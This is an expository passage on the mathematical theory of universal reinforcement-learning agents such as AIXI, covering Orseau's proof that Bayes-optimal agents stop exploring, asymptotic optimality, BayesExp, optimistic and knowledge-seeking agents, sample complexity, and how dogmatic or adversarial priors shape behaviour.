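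The theorem's condition must hold on the histories that π produces in the true environment. It is not enough for each πₜ to do well on histories that it has produced itself. In the room, let π be the policy that tries all the codes. By step 10,240 the door is open, and a Bayes-optimal agent that takes over then will earn 1 per step. If the same agent acts from the start, at discount 0.99, it never leaves the chair and its value stays 0.40 below the best value forever. The theorem applies to the agent acting from the start only if the condition holds on the histories that the agent itself produces.

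Leike finds that the agent could get around this by exploring until some step t and exploiting afterwards, if t were late enough. But the agent cannot check whether t is late enough without knowing the true environment.

Hutter showed that the condition holds after every history in ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states, provided the agent's effective horizon grows without limit. In an ergodic process, the agent gets from any state to any other in a finite expected time, whatever its policy. Let πₜ ignore everything that happened before step t and explore from scratch. A fixed number of steps is enough to learn any one such process to a given accuracy, and as the horizon grows, those steps carry a shrinking share of the total weight on future rewards. With the weights 1/(k(k + 1)), for example, 1,000 steps of exploration carry half of the remaining weight if they start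 at step 1,000, but only 1 per cent if they start at step 99,000. The argument fails with a geometric discount of 0.99, because 1,000 steps then carry more than 99.99 per cent of the remaining weight whenever they start.

Leike adds that the agent's list must contain only ergodic processes. AIXI's list also includes environments with traps, so AIXI lacks this guarantee even when its true environment is ergodic. The possibility of a trap can keep it from exploring even when no trap exists.

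Daniil Ryabko and Hutter extended the search for self-optimising policies beyond Markov problems in work that began to appear in 2006. They call an environment value-stable if, roughly, an agent that has taken any k actions can get back to the best average reward while losing an amount of reward that grows more slowly than k. A lock that freezes for √k steps after a failure at step k is value-stable, since the agent loses only 100 steps if it fails at step 10,000. If the lock freezes for k steps instead, it is not value-stable, because a single failure can lose as many steps as the agent has already taken. Ryabko and Hutter proved that for any countable list of value-stable environments, some policy achieves the best long-run average reward in whichever one is true. Leike later used recoverability, a condition that carries the idea over to discounted value.

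### Orseau's proof

None of these results covers AIXI's full class of computable environments. In his 2005 book, Hutter nevertheless expected AIXI to be "universally optimal". In 2010, Laurent Orseau proved that no Bayes-optimal agent with a fixed prior over all computable environments is asymptotically optimal in that class.

A shorter list of candidates shows how such an agent stops exploring. Action β always gives a reward of 0.5. In environment μ, action α always gives 0. In environment νₛ, α gives 0 before step s and 1 from step s onwards. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to μ and 1/(2s(s + 1)) to νₛ for each s = 1, 2, 3, …. Its discount factor is 0.9, so a one-step test of α is worthwhile only if the probability that α now gives 1 is above 1/11.

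Suppose the agent tries α at step t and gets 0. This rules out every change up to step t and leaves a probability of 1/(t + 2) that α will ever become good. As long as the agent takes β, all the remaining environments give it the same percepts, so that probability stays at 1/(t + 2). The probability that the change has already happened rises, but it can never exceed 1/(t + 2). After a failure at step 9 or later, it therefore stays below 1/11, and the agent never tries α again. If μ is true, the agent tries α at most nine times. If α becomes good after the last attempt, the agent keeps taking β and collecting 0.5 per step, although α would give it 1.

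AIXI's list contains far more environments than this, and its prior might strongly favor ones in which α leads to high reward. In some of these, for instance, the next attempt might bring that reward only after a long delay. The proof therefore needs an environment in which the agent eventually stops trying α, however optimistic its prior. In Leike's version, β again gives 1/2, but α leads into a corridor where every reward is 0 until the agent returns to the start. An agent that enters at step t stays in the corridor for one effective horizon, calculated with ε = 1/t. At discount 0.99, this takes 459 steps if it enters at step 100, and 917 if it enters at step 10,000. At most 1/t of the discount weight remains after the corridor, so the agent's value on entering is at most 1/t.

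The proof that a Bayes-optimal agent enters only finitely often is by contradiction:

1. Suppose it enters infinitely often. Its true value at those moments is at most 1/t, which shrinks to zero.
2. By on-policy convergence, the value that the mixture assigns to its plan at those moments must also shrink to zero.
3. The agent could instead plan to take β forever, which has value 1/2 in μ. Since μ is deterministic and has predicted every percept correctly, its posterior probability never falls below its prior probability w(μ). The plan to take β forever therefore has a value of at least w(μ)/2 in the mixture.
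4. The Bayes-optimal agent always chooses a plan with the highest value in the mixture, so the value of its plan cannot fall below w(μ)/2. This contradicts the second step.

With w(μ) = 0.01, for example, taking β forever has a mixture value of at least 0.005. From step 400 onwards, the true value of entering the corridor is at most 0.0025. The agent can therefore enter only if the mixture value of entering exceeds the true value by at least 0.0025. By on-policy convergence, the agent's predictions become accurate enough that this can happen only finitely many times, so it eventually stops exploring.

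Now let t₀ be a step after the agent's last attempt in μ, and let ν be an environment that is identical to μ before t₀ but in which α gives a reward of 1 at every step from t₀ on. ν can be computed from the program for μ and the number t₀, so it has a positive prior probability. In ν the agent receives the same percepts as in μ, so it takes the same actions, and from t₀ on it always takes β. Its value is then 1/2 at every step, while the best value is 1, so even the average gap over time does not go to zero.

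A program for μ has to calculate the corridor's length, so the discount must have a computable horizon. The journal version includes this condition in its title, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (Orseau, 2013).

### Is it wrong to stop?

Orseau calls this behaviour the "good enough effect". At some point the agent judges its current strategy good enough that it expects further exploration to lose more reward than it gains. In ν it then keeps receiving exactly the rewards it predicts, and nothing it observes gives it a reason to reconsider.

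One reply is that stopping may be reasonable. Stopping is optimal in μ, where an agent that enters the corridor at step 10,000 gives up a value of 0.5 for one of at most 0.0001. The agent cannot distinguish μ from ν without trying α, so any rule that would make it explore enough to succeed in ν would also lose it reward in μ. Asymptotic optimality takes into account the reward the agent misses, but not the reward it would have given up to find it.

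Leike gives a bandit problem that shows how much reward an agent can lose by exploring. One arm always gives slightly less than 1. One of n other arms gives 1 and the rest give 0, and the agent doesn't know which is which. With n = 100, a reward of 0.99 on the known arm and a discount of 0.99, an agent that searches for the best arm pulls 49.5 bad ones on average and loses about 49 units of reward. It then gains 0.01 per step, so it needs about 4,900 steps to recover the loss, more than ten times its effective horizon of 459 steps. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore stays with the known arm forever. Few people would advise against this, even though the agent never reaches the best value.

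The strength of this defence depends on the agent's prior. In the bandit problem the probabilities are given, so anyone can check that the search is a bad bet. In a general environment somebody has to choose them, and once the agent has stopped exploring, its experience may never correct a bad choice. In an online discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a paper on the dangers of exploration, a reader asked why the lesson was not simply to prefer Bayes-optimality to asymptotic optimality. Someone replying for the paper agreed that a Bayes-optimal agent balances learning and safety less badly, but said that how much it explores and learns "all depends on its prior", so the right balance is not guaranteed.

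## 2011 to 2015: how much exploration is enough, and the first agents that do it

Orseau proved that a Bayes-optimal agent explores too little to reach the best value in every computable environment, but he left open whether any other agent can do better. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) found that the answer depends on how strictly one defines success and how far ahead the agent looks.

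### Three kinds of convergence

After any history, the gap is the difference between the best achievable value and the value of the agent's policy. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if, in every environment in the class, this gap shrinks to zero with probability one. It is asymptotically optimal in mean if the expected gap shrinks to zero, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over all steps so far shrinks to zero with probability one. Both values are measured from the current history, so an agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal there.

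A strongly optimal agent is also optimal in the other two senses, but neither of those two implies the other. The table shows three agents whose gap is large at some steps and zero at all others.

| When the gap is large | Strong | In mean | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| at each step t with probability 1/t, independently | no | yes | yes |
| at steps 2, 4, 8, 16, … | no | no | yes |
| for each k, throughout steps 2ᵏ to 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 with probability 1/k | no | yes | no |

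In the last row, the probability of a large gap at a given step approaches zero over time. But with probability one, the agent fails throughout infinitely many of these blocks, and by the end of each block it fails in, it has failed on at least half of its steps so far.

### A path that may open later

Leike gives an example of how much exploration asymptotic optimality requires. In a numerical version, the agent has a discount of 0.9 and receives a reward of 0.05 per step if it stays where it is. It can instead take a path of 22 steps without reward, which is as long as the effective horizon for ε = 0.1. In one environment, the path only leads back to the start. In environment νₖ, an agent that sets out at step k or later reaches a place where it receives a reward of 1 per step forever.

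Once the path is open, setting out has value 0.9²² = 0.098, about twice the value of staying. An agent that sets out at step 1,000 and finds nothing can rule out ν₁ to ν₁₀₀₀, but the path might still open at step 1,001 or later. If the agent stops exploring for good, it then has a gap of 0.048 forever in infinitely many environments on the list.

Shorter attempts don't help, because an agent that turns back after 21 steps has received 21 zeros, as it would have in every other environment on the list. The agent must therefore explore infinitely often, each time for a whole effective horizon. It doesn't need to go further for this ε, because rewards beyond the horizon change the value by at most ε. But the gap has to fall below every ε > 0, so there can be no upper limit on the length of its attempts.

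If the path never opens, the agent's value each time it sets out is only 0.005, because it earns nothing for 22 steps and then goes back to earning 0.05. A deterministic agent that keeps trying falls short by 0.045 each time, so it is not strongly optimal, and one that stops trying is not even weakly optimal.

### What deterministic agents cannot do

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, for any computable discount. The proof constructs an environment to defeat a given policy:

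1. Let μ be an environment where "up" always pays 1/2 and "down" pays 0. Suppose the policy is strongly optimal. If it chose "down" for a block of steps that held more than a quarter of its discount weight, its value at the start of the block would be at most 3/8. Such a block has three steps at discount 0.9 and 29 at discount 0.99. The policy can play only finitely many of them, so there is a step T after which it plays no more.
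2. Let ν be identical to μ until T. After T, completing a block of that length makes "down" pay 1 from then on.
3. The policy receives the same percepts in ν as in μ, so it never completes a block and its value is never more than 1/2. Always choosing "down" has a value of at least 3/4.

A program for ν needs only the number T and the discount, so ν is computable even if the policy is not.

Leike stresses that the theorem applies only to deterministic policies. Suppose an agent with discount 0.9 chooses "down" at step t with probability t^(−1/3), independently each time. The probability of three in a row is then about 1/t, which is high enough for infinitely many such blocks to occur. Yet the agent's expected loss over the coming steps shrinks to zero, because it becomes increasingly likely to choose "up". In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and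 Hutter (2019) found a randomising agent that is strongly optimal whenever the horizon is bounded.

Lattimore and Hutter also proved that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal. An environment can run the same program as the agent to predict its next action, then give a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other, so the agent gets 0 at every step when it could have got 1. They think this matters less than it might seem, because such an environment is about as complex as the agent and the world is not usually adversarial. But they concede that an environment containing another learning agent could start an arms race in complexity.

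Their last impossibility result concerns agents whose horizon grows with age. With the weights 1/(k(k + 1)), half of the weight remaining at step 1 million lies before step 2 million, so an agent that explores for that long has used half its life on one attempt. Suppose "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 1/4. Every time an agent chooses "down" from step t to step 2t, its average value up to step 2t falls at least 1/64 below the best, so a weakly optimal agent can do this only finitely many times. Now suppose that in another environment "down" gives 1 after an agent has chosen it throughout a later block of this kind. The agent never completes that block, so its value stays at 1/2 or less, while always choosing "down" has a value of at least 5/8. So no deterministic policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal with these weights. Leike reports that Lattimore extended this in 2013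 to every discount whose effective horizon does not become negligible compared with the agent's age.

A growing horizon helped in Hutter's self-optimising theorem for ergodic Markov decision processes, where the time needed to learn the environment stays fixed, but in a general environment the agent may have more to test as its horizon grows.

### Bursts of random actions

Lattimore and Hutter constructed a weakly optimal agent for geometric discounting, where the horizon is constant. It has two actions and a list of all deterministic computable environments in a fixed order. Normally it follows the best policy for the first environment on the list that agrees with its whole history. At step t, with probability 1/t, it instead starts a burst of random actions that lasts log t steps.

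The agent moves down the list when a percept contradicts its current model. It never moves past the true environment, so it eventually settles on some model. Suppose the best policy for that model had a large gap in the true environment on a lasting fraction of steps. Then, with probability one, infinitely many bursts would start at such steps. Once bursts are longer than the effective horizon, each has a fixed chance of choosing exactly the actions that are best in the true environment, so one would eventually do so and produce a percept that contradicts the model. But the agent has already settled on the model, so the gap cannot be large on a lasting fraction of steps.

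With natural logarithms, the bursts take up only about (ln n)²/2 of the first n steps, or about 95 of the first million.

But they are extremely slow to find anything. A burst long enough for the path of 22 steps can start only after about 3.6 billion steps, and it then has a one in 4 million chance of choosing the right action 22 times in a row. Since only about ln n bursts have started by step n, the number of steps the agent can expect to wait has about 1.8 million digits. Also, no program can carry out the search for the first consistent environment. Lattimore and Hutter's aim was to show that weak optimality is possible at all. They expected that AIXI would also become weakly optimal if it explored in a similar way.

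### Agents that seek knowledge

An agent could save much of this time by exploring where it expects to learn something. In 2011, Orseau introduced knowledge-seeking agents, which maximise what they learn and ignore reward. Aslanides describes them as utility agents, a broader class than reinforcement learners, because they do not depend on an external reward signal.

One kind of knowledge-seeking agent seeks entropy. It values a percept at −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability its mixture gives that percept, so it prefers percepts the mixture cannot predict. In 2013 Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter proposed an agent that instead seeks information gain, which is the entropy of the agent's probabilities over environments before a percept minus their entropy afterwards.

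The two differ when there is noise. Take again the lock that is live with probability 0.2 and clicks with probability 3/4 if live and 1/4 if dead. Suppose the agent can also toss a coin that it knows to be fair.

| Action | Entropy of the next percept | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| toss the coin | 1 bit | 0 |
| press the button | 0.93 bits | 0.12 bits |

The entropy-seeking agent tosses the coin forever, since each toss has one bit of entropy, the maximum for a percept with two possible outcomes. The information-seeking agent presses the button. A click would leave it less certain than before, because the probability of a live lock would move closer to 1/2, giving an information gain of −0.26 bits. Silence would give a gain of 0.33 bits. The expected gain is never negative, and its total over the agent's whole life cannot exceed the entropy of the prior, which is 0.72 bits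 here.

In deterministic environments the two agents behave identically, because only the agent's ignorance makes a percept unpredictable. Leike notes an exception for environments that can end. Suppose one action distinguishes two environments but ends either one with probability 0.9, while another doesn't distinguish them and ends either one with probability 0.5. The entropy-seeking agent prefers the uninformative action, which scores 0.50 bits against 0.43 for the informative one.

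Orseau and his colleagues proved that the information-seeking agent also learns the value of policies it does not follow, which a Bayes-optimal agent may never do. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes both kinds of knowledge-seeking agent as strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments. This does not contradict Lattimore and Hutter's theorem if "optimal" refers to the knowledge these agents seek rather than to reward. In an environment where "up" always gives a reward of 1/2, an agent that keeps testing "down" continues to lose reward.

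### BayesExp

BayesExp, which Lattimore presented in 2013, alternates between seeking information and seeking reward. Its threshold εₜ gradually falls to zero, and H is the effective horizon at step t for ε = εₜ.

1. Repeat the following forever.
2. Calculate the largest information gain that any policy can expect over the next H steps.
3. If this is greater than εₜ, follow the policy that achieves it for H steps.
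4. Otherwise, follow the Bayes-optimal policy for one step.

Because of line 3, the agent finishes every exploration it starts and does not turn back halfway along a path.

In the room with 1,024 equally likely codes, a Bayes-optimal agent with a discount of 0.99 never leaves its chair. BayesExp, with the same discount and the threshold t^(−1/3), stays in the chair for 163 steps. At step 164 the threshold is 0.183 and the horizon is 170 steps, long enough to try 17 codes. The expected information gain from trying them is 0.190 bits, which exceeds the threshold, so the agent leaves the chair and starts searching. Each failure makes the remaining codes more likely, and the threshold keeps falling, so the agent continues until the door opens.

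BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in any countable class of environments, including ones that involve chance, if H never shrinks and H/εₜ grows more slowly than t. Roughly, the limit on H/εₜ makes the share of steps spent exploring shrink towards zero. In the room, the prior has an entropy of 10 bits and each exploration phase before step t has an expected gain of more than εₜ, so there are on average at most 10/εₜ phases, each lasting at most H steps. With the threshold t^(−1/3), exploration takes up on average at most 46 per cent of the first million steps and 0.7 per cent of the first billion.

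A suitable threshold exists whenever the effective horizon becomes negligible compared with the agent's age. Together with Lattimore's impossibility result, this implies that a deterministic agent can be weakly optimal in all computable environments if and only if the effective horizon grows more slowly than time.

To keep its guarantee, BayesExp sometimes explores with a policy that has a lower value under its own mixture than the policy it would otherwise follow. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, call this irrational. They also object to exploration phases that ignore reward. Suppose one option is known to give a reward between 0 and 0.3 and another between 0.7 and 0.8. An agent that wants to reduce its uncertainty may explore the first, even though the second always gives more. *Exploration Potential* (2016) proposes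 a measure of exploration that, unlike information gain, takes rewards into account. An agent is asymptotically optimal if and only if it meets an exploration criterion based on this measure.

### Optimistic agents

Sunehag and Hutter's agents are optimistic. They test whether an option is as good as it might be, but not how bad a poor option is. R-max and UCRL2 do the same in Markov decision processes, whereas *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) assumes only that the environment belongs to a known finite class.

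If the environments in the class are deterministic, the agent picks the one in which it could obtain the highest value, among those that agree with its history, and follows the best policy for it. When a percept contradicts the chosen environment, the agent removes that environment from the class and picks again.

In the room, with a discount of 0.99, entering a working code is worth more than staying in the chair, so the agent assumes the first code on its list is right and enters it. If the door stays shut, it assumes the next code is right and enters that, and so on until the door opens. With a discount of 0.9, it rightly stays in the chair, because even a correct code would not be worth entering.

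The agent eventually acts optimally. With finitely many environments, there can be only finitely many contradictions, and after the last one the agent receives exactly the rewards that its chosen environment predicts. That environment had the highest value of all those left in the class, including the true one, so the agent does at least as well as the best policy for the true environment. The proof relies on geometric discounting, which keeps plans consistent over time, so the agent has no reason to switch before a contradiction.

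The same argument limits the number of mistakes. A gap above ε can occur only within one effective horizon before a contradiction. With N environments, the agent therefore has such a gap on at most

N · ln(1/ε)/(1 − γ)

steps. For the room, with ε = 0.01 and discount 0.99, this is about 470,000 steps.

If the environments involve chance, a percept may never rule one out completely. The agent then drops an environment when the history's probability in that environment is less than z times its highest probability in any environment in the class. In the example of the clicking lock, each silence is three times as likely if the lock is dead. With z = 0.01, the agent drops the live lock once it has heard five more silences than clicks. The probability of dropping the true environment by bad luck is at most z(N − 1), which is 1 per cent here. For a live lock, the actual probability is at most 0.4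 per cent. If the true environment stays in the class, the gap eventually falls below any given ε and stays there.

Optimism is also open to objections. Sunehag and Hutter compare an option known to pay between 0.2 and 0.85 with one known to pay between 0.7 and 0.8. Their agent prefers the first, although its expected reward is 0.525 against 0.75 if all amounts in each range are equally likely. They admit that this breaks the usual axioms of rational choice, which only a Bayes-optimal agent satisfies, and they propose looser ones. They argue that the usual axioms suit an agent that can plan its entire life at once, but that an agent that has to plan over a much shorter period will keep a poor policy for too long if it always maximises expected reward over that period. This argument is stronger for agents that can actually run than for an ideal agent like AIXI.

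### How many mistakes an agent must make

Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, extended the count of mistakes to stochastic environments. An agent's sample complexity is an upper bound on the number of steps on which its gap exceeds ε. The bound must hold with high probability in every environment of the class.

The algorithm, Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning (MERL), considers policies that are optimal for at least one remaining environment. At each step, it finds the policy whose predicted value differs most between two remaining environments. If the difference is large enough, MERL follows that policy for about one effective horizon. The policy's true value must differ from at least one of the two predictions by at least half that difference. If the difference is too small, all the remaining environments predict nearly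 the same rewards for each policy, and MERL follows the best policy for any one of them.

MERL compares the total reward it received during each exploration with the total that each of the two environments predicted. It discards an environment when these differences add up to more than chance could plausibly explain. It cannot count outcomes the way algorithms for Markov decision processes do, because no history occurs twice.

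With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, MERL's sample complexity is, apart from logarithmic factors,

N / (ε²(1 − γ)).

The factor 1/ε² replaces the ln(1/ε) of the deterministic case because detecting a difference of size ε through noise takes about 1/ε² attempts. The constants are so large that the theorem's bound exceeds 10¹⁶ steps for 1,024 environments, a discount of 0.99, ε = 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence. MERL's computation time also grows exponentially with the horizon.

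For some classes of N environments, no algorithm can improve on the dependence on N. Lattimore and colleagues describe N environments with N actions each, where a different action is slightly better than the rest in each environment. Finding the better action is a bandit problem with N arms, and the agent has to test every arm. The codes in the room are similar, because a failed code rules out only one environment.

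Many classes have more structure than this. If ten buttons each either work or do not, there are 1,024 possible environments, but a single press can rule out half of them. Sunehag and Hutter (2015) describe such classes by laws, partial environments that the agent can combine, and prove bounds that grow with the number of laws. The button example has 20 laws, two for each button. For Markov decision processes with S states, a bound based on the number of environments grows exponentially with S, while the true dependence is at most quadratic. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration*, Lattimore and Hutter (2014) found that a careful combination of the Bayes-optimal policy with an exploring one achieves the best possible worst-case bounds in a very general class, and adapts when the environment is easier than the worst case.

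An infinite class can also have a finite bound if a finite number of environments approximate all the others. Lattimore and colleagues define the distance between two environments as the largest difference in value over all policies and histories. If every environment in the class is within ε of at least one of N environments, a modified MERL has the same bound with this N, for an error of 2ε. For a countable class, Sunehag and Hutter's agent starts with a few environments and gradually adds more, and its number of mistakes depends on how quickly it adds them. No finite set of environments approximates the class of all computable environments in this way, and Lattimore and colleagues note that no agent has a finite sample complexity that holds for the whole class.

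## 2015: how the choice of prior decides what a Bayesian agent tries

BayesExp and the optimistic agents follow rules that make them explore, but what a Bayes-optimal agent tries depends on its prior.

AIXI's prior depends on a reference machine, the universal computer that runs the program for each environment. For prediction, the choice of machine matters little. Any universal computer can run another's programs using an interpreter of fixed length, so changing the machine lengthens the shortest programs by at most that amount. The number of errors in predicting a computable sequence is at most proportional to the length of its shortest program, so a badly chosen machine adds only a limited number of errors.

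Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that AIXI may never recover from a bad prior. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, so it can learn from every mistake, but an agent may never take the actions that would correct its prior.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter's main construction makes a Bayes-optimal agent follow a policy that someone has chosen in advance. Any policy that a program can compute will do. The version in Leike's thesis works as follows, with ε = 0.01:

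1. Give each environment on the agent's list a copy. As long as the agent follows the chosen policy, the copy produces the same percepts with the same probabilities as the original. From the first deviation on, the copy gives a reward of 0 forever.
2. Move 99 per cent of each environment's prior probability to its copy. The original keeps 1 per cent, so the true environment still has a positive probability.
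3. While the agent obeys, original and copy give every percept the same probability, so Bayes' rule multiplies both by the same number. The odds between them stay at 99 to 1 forever.
4. Obeying therefore has the same value as under the old prior. Deviating has value 0 in the copies and at most 1 in the originals, so its value in the mixture is at most 0.01. The agent obeys whenever it expects the chosen policy to have a value above 0.01.

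Leike and Hutter call this prior dogmatic because the fear of hell makes the agent conform to an arbitrary ideology. Their own proof uses a single environment that imitates the whole mixture. Using a separate copy for each environment extends the argument to lists that do not contain their own mixture.

The agent can still learn a good deal while it follows the chosen policy. Suppose the lock is live with probability 0.2 and dead with probability 0.8, and the policy is to press the left button at every step. In the copies, any other action is a trap.

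| Percepts so far | Live, no trap | Live, trap | Dead, no trap | Dead, trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.002 | 0.198 | 0.008 | 0.792 |
| click | 0.004 | 0.424 | 0.006 | 0.566 |
| click, click | 0.007 | 0.685 | 0.003 | 0.305 |
| click, click, silence | 0.004 | 0.424 | 0.006 | 0.566 |

Each percept changes the probability that the lock is live, exactly as it did without the copies. But the two trap columns always add up to 0.99.

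Suppose the chosen policy in the room with the coded door is to sit in the chair. An agent with discount 0.99 now stays seated even if it knows the code, because the dogmatic prior lowers the value of opening the door from 0.90 to 0.009, while the chair has value 0.5. If the chair gave only 0.005 per step, the agent would get up, because 0.005 is less than 0.009. It would then act exactly as it would have under the old prior, since its actions would no longer make any difference in the copies. Seeing the door open would rule out all the copies at once.

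The reference machine behind this prior can be very close to an ordinary one. Dividing a probability by 100 corresponds to adding 6.6 bits of program length, so on the dogmatic machine the program for each original environment needs at most 7 extra bits, the length of one ASCII character. This hardly affects a predictor, because the bound on its total lifetime error rises by only 6.6 bits. For an agent, the same change can prevent even one exploratory action. This goes further than Orseau's earlier proof that every Bayes-optimal agent stops exploring too early in some computable environment.

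### Worse than guessing

AIXI cannot succeed in every computable environment, and with a bad prior it can fail even at simple tasks. Leike and Hutter consider an agent that has to predict a sequence of bits and gets a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. Suppose every bit is 1, and the agent's prior is dogmatic about the policy of predicting 1, 0, 0 over and over. The agent follows this policy and gets every third bit right, for an average reward of 1/3 per step, while tossing a coin would average 1/2. It learns to predict its own failures perfectly, but it does not switch because it assigns a probability of 0.99 to being punished forever if it gives the right answer instead.

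The one exception is an agent that cares only about the next reward, which Leike and Hutter describe as so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it. This agent succeeds at the task because obeying earns nothing when the chosen policy is about to predict 0, so even a small chance of a reward makes it worth disobeying.

With a longer horizon, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI fail even in a bandit. If one arm always gives a reward of 0.02 and another always gives 1, an agent with ε = 0.01 and a prior that is dogmatic about the first arm will pull that arm forever. In a Markov decision process, the agent can get stuck in any loop whose value stays above ε.

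With a smaller ε, the agent follows the chosen policy after more histories. At discount 0.99, the effective horizon is 459 steps. There are only finitely many histories of that length, and the policy has a positive expected value after each of them, so an ε below all these values makes the agent follow the policy for all 459 steps. Leike and Hutter conclude that for any computable policy there is a version of AIXI whose initial value is within 0.01, or any other margin, of that policy's value in every environment. However, this requires a less natural machine, since a very small ε takes more than 7 bits.

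### A prior that makes every action equal

The indifference prior works only for agents with a finite lifetime. On its reference machine, each program must begin with one bit for every step of the agent's life. If the bit for a step is 1, the machine swaps the agent's two possible actions at that step before passing the result to the rest of the program.

Suppose the agent lives for two steps, and the rest of the program describes an environment that gives 1 for "left" and 0 for "right". The two extra bits produce four equally likely versions, which reward left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right. Whatever the agent does, it expects a total reward of 1. The agent can infer the first extra bit from the first reward, but it learns nothing about the second, so the first reward doesn't help it choose its second action. The same holds for every other program and every finite lifetime.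 Every policy is therefore Bayes-optimal, and the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

This is a much larger distortion than the dogmatic prior. For a lifetime of 1,000 steps, every program gets 1,000 bits longer, and the method fails if the agent runs for more steps than the machine allows for. Predictors have a similar weakness, since they may predict poorly for the first 1,000 steps of a sequence whose shortest program is longer than 1,000 bits.

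Leike adds a prior that defeats AIXItl, Hutter's computable relative of AIXI. AIXItl only runs programs that it has proved never overestimate their own value. The machine that defines Leike's prior searches for a contradiction in arithmetic while it runs each program, and would report an impossible value of 2 if it found one. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and the machine gives the same outputs as an ordinary one. But arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, so AIXItl cannot prove that any program meets its requirement and therefore runs none.

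### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter had proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal for every universal prior. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* contains a matching theorem for Bayesian predictors.

Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Their proof assumes the opposite, that some policy B does at least as well as policy A in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then act differently after some history that both can produce. A "buddy environment" for A replays the percepts of that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes A's next action and 0 forever if it takes any other. A does better than B in this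 environment, which contradicts the assumption.

A policy that sits in the chair forever is Pareto optimal, because in one computable environment sitting down on the first step leads to heaven and pressing a button leads to hell. This is true even though searching for the code seems clearly better in the room, at least for a patient agent. An agent that always pulls the worst arm of a bandit is also Pareto optimal.

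Leike extended the proof to policies that randomise. If policy A takes an action with probability 0.6 and policy B takes it with probability 0.5, A has the higher value in an environment that rewards this action forever. This buddy environment is computable even if A is not, because its program needs only one finite history and one action. It also has finitely many hidden states, so restricting the class to finite POMDPs doesn't avoid the result.

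### Intelligence relative to a prior

In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence based on an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The score of a policy π is its value in each environment, weighted by the prior:

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν)

This sum is the policy's initial value in the Bayesian mixture, so AIXI has the highest possible score by definition if the measure uses AIXI's own prior. Hutter had also proved that AIXI is balanced Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy has a higher prior-weighted average value. This is equivalent to having the highest possible score.

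No policy scores exactly 0 or 1, because the list includes one environment that always gives reward 0 and another that always gives reward 1. Scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high, since an agent that minimises reward faces the same problem with the rewards reversed. Because of discounting, a computable policy can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. With a discount factor of 0.99, a lookup table of AIXI's actions for the first 459 steps comes within 0.01.

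The scores can change completely when the agent and the measure use different priors. For AIXI with any prior, one can choose a measure that puts a weight of 0.99 on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and any policy that starts differently scores at least 0.99. AIXI can also score close to the minimum under a fixed measure, if its prior makes it dogmatic about a policy that scores that badly. If the measure uses a suitable prior, even a policy of doing nothing scores within any chosen margin of the maximum.

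### Is AIXI optimal?

These results undermined most of the case for AIXI as an objective standard. The table is based on Leike's list of possible standards and adds one from his paper with Hutter.

| Standard | Does AIXI meet it? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| best value in the true environment | no | the agent would have to know the environment in advance |
| Pareto optimality | yes | every policy meets it |
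| Bayes optimality, balanced Pareto optimality, maximal Legg–Hutter intelligence | yes, under its own prior | a different prior favours a different policy |
| self-optimising behaviour | no | no policy achieves it in all computable environments |
| asymptotic optimality | no | some other agents achieve it, but only by exploring a great deal |
| sublinear regret | no | traps make it impossible for any policy |

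Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory of intelligence" that depends on the choice of reference machine. Leike considers asymptotic optimality the only standard on the list that is both objective and hard to meet, but he is not satisfied with it either, because performance over any finite number of steps doesn't count toward it.

One could object that nobody would choose a dogmatic machine, and Leike and Hutter agree that theirs are unnatural. They hope these examples will help in the search for a natural machine, but "natural" is hard to define. *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) gives the example of a computer that prints one particular string of a million random bits when its input is 0, and passes any input beginning with 1 to an ordinary computer. This computer is universal, and it gives that string a probability above 1/2, whereas the ordinary computer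 gives it about 2 to the power −1,000,000.

Müller noticed that the odd computer can imitate the ordinary one with a single extra bit, while the ordinary one needs about a million bits to imitate the odd one. He therefore imagined a random walk among all universal computers. At each step, the current computer reads a random bit and from then on behaves like some other computer. If the walk settled into stable long-run frequencies, computers that are hard to imitate would come up rarely, and the frequencies would measure naturalness without favouring any particular machine.

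But Müller proved that no such frequencies exist. There is an infinite chain of universal computers, each of which imitates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1, so the walk can enter the chain and never return. He compares this to a computer virus that keeps producing slightly modified copies of itself. Some smaller sets of computers have stable frequencies, but someone has to choose the set. If one set works, so does the set in which every computer's outputs have been renamed in the same way, and neither naming is more natural than the other. Müller argues that any other method will fail because of the same ambiguity.

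A more modest proposal is to accept only machines that can imitate a given reference machine, and be imitated by it, with short programs. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the problem to the choice of the reference machine. The restriction might not even exclude dogmatic priors. The dogmatic machine needs 7 bits to imitate the ordinary one, and the ordinary machine can imitate the dogmatic one with a fairly short program if the chosen policy is as simple as "sit in the chair".

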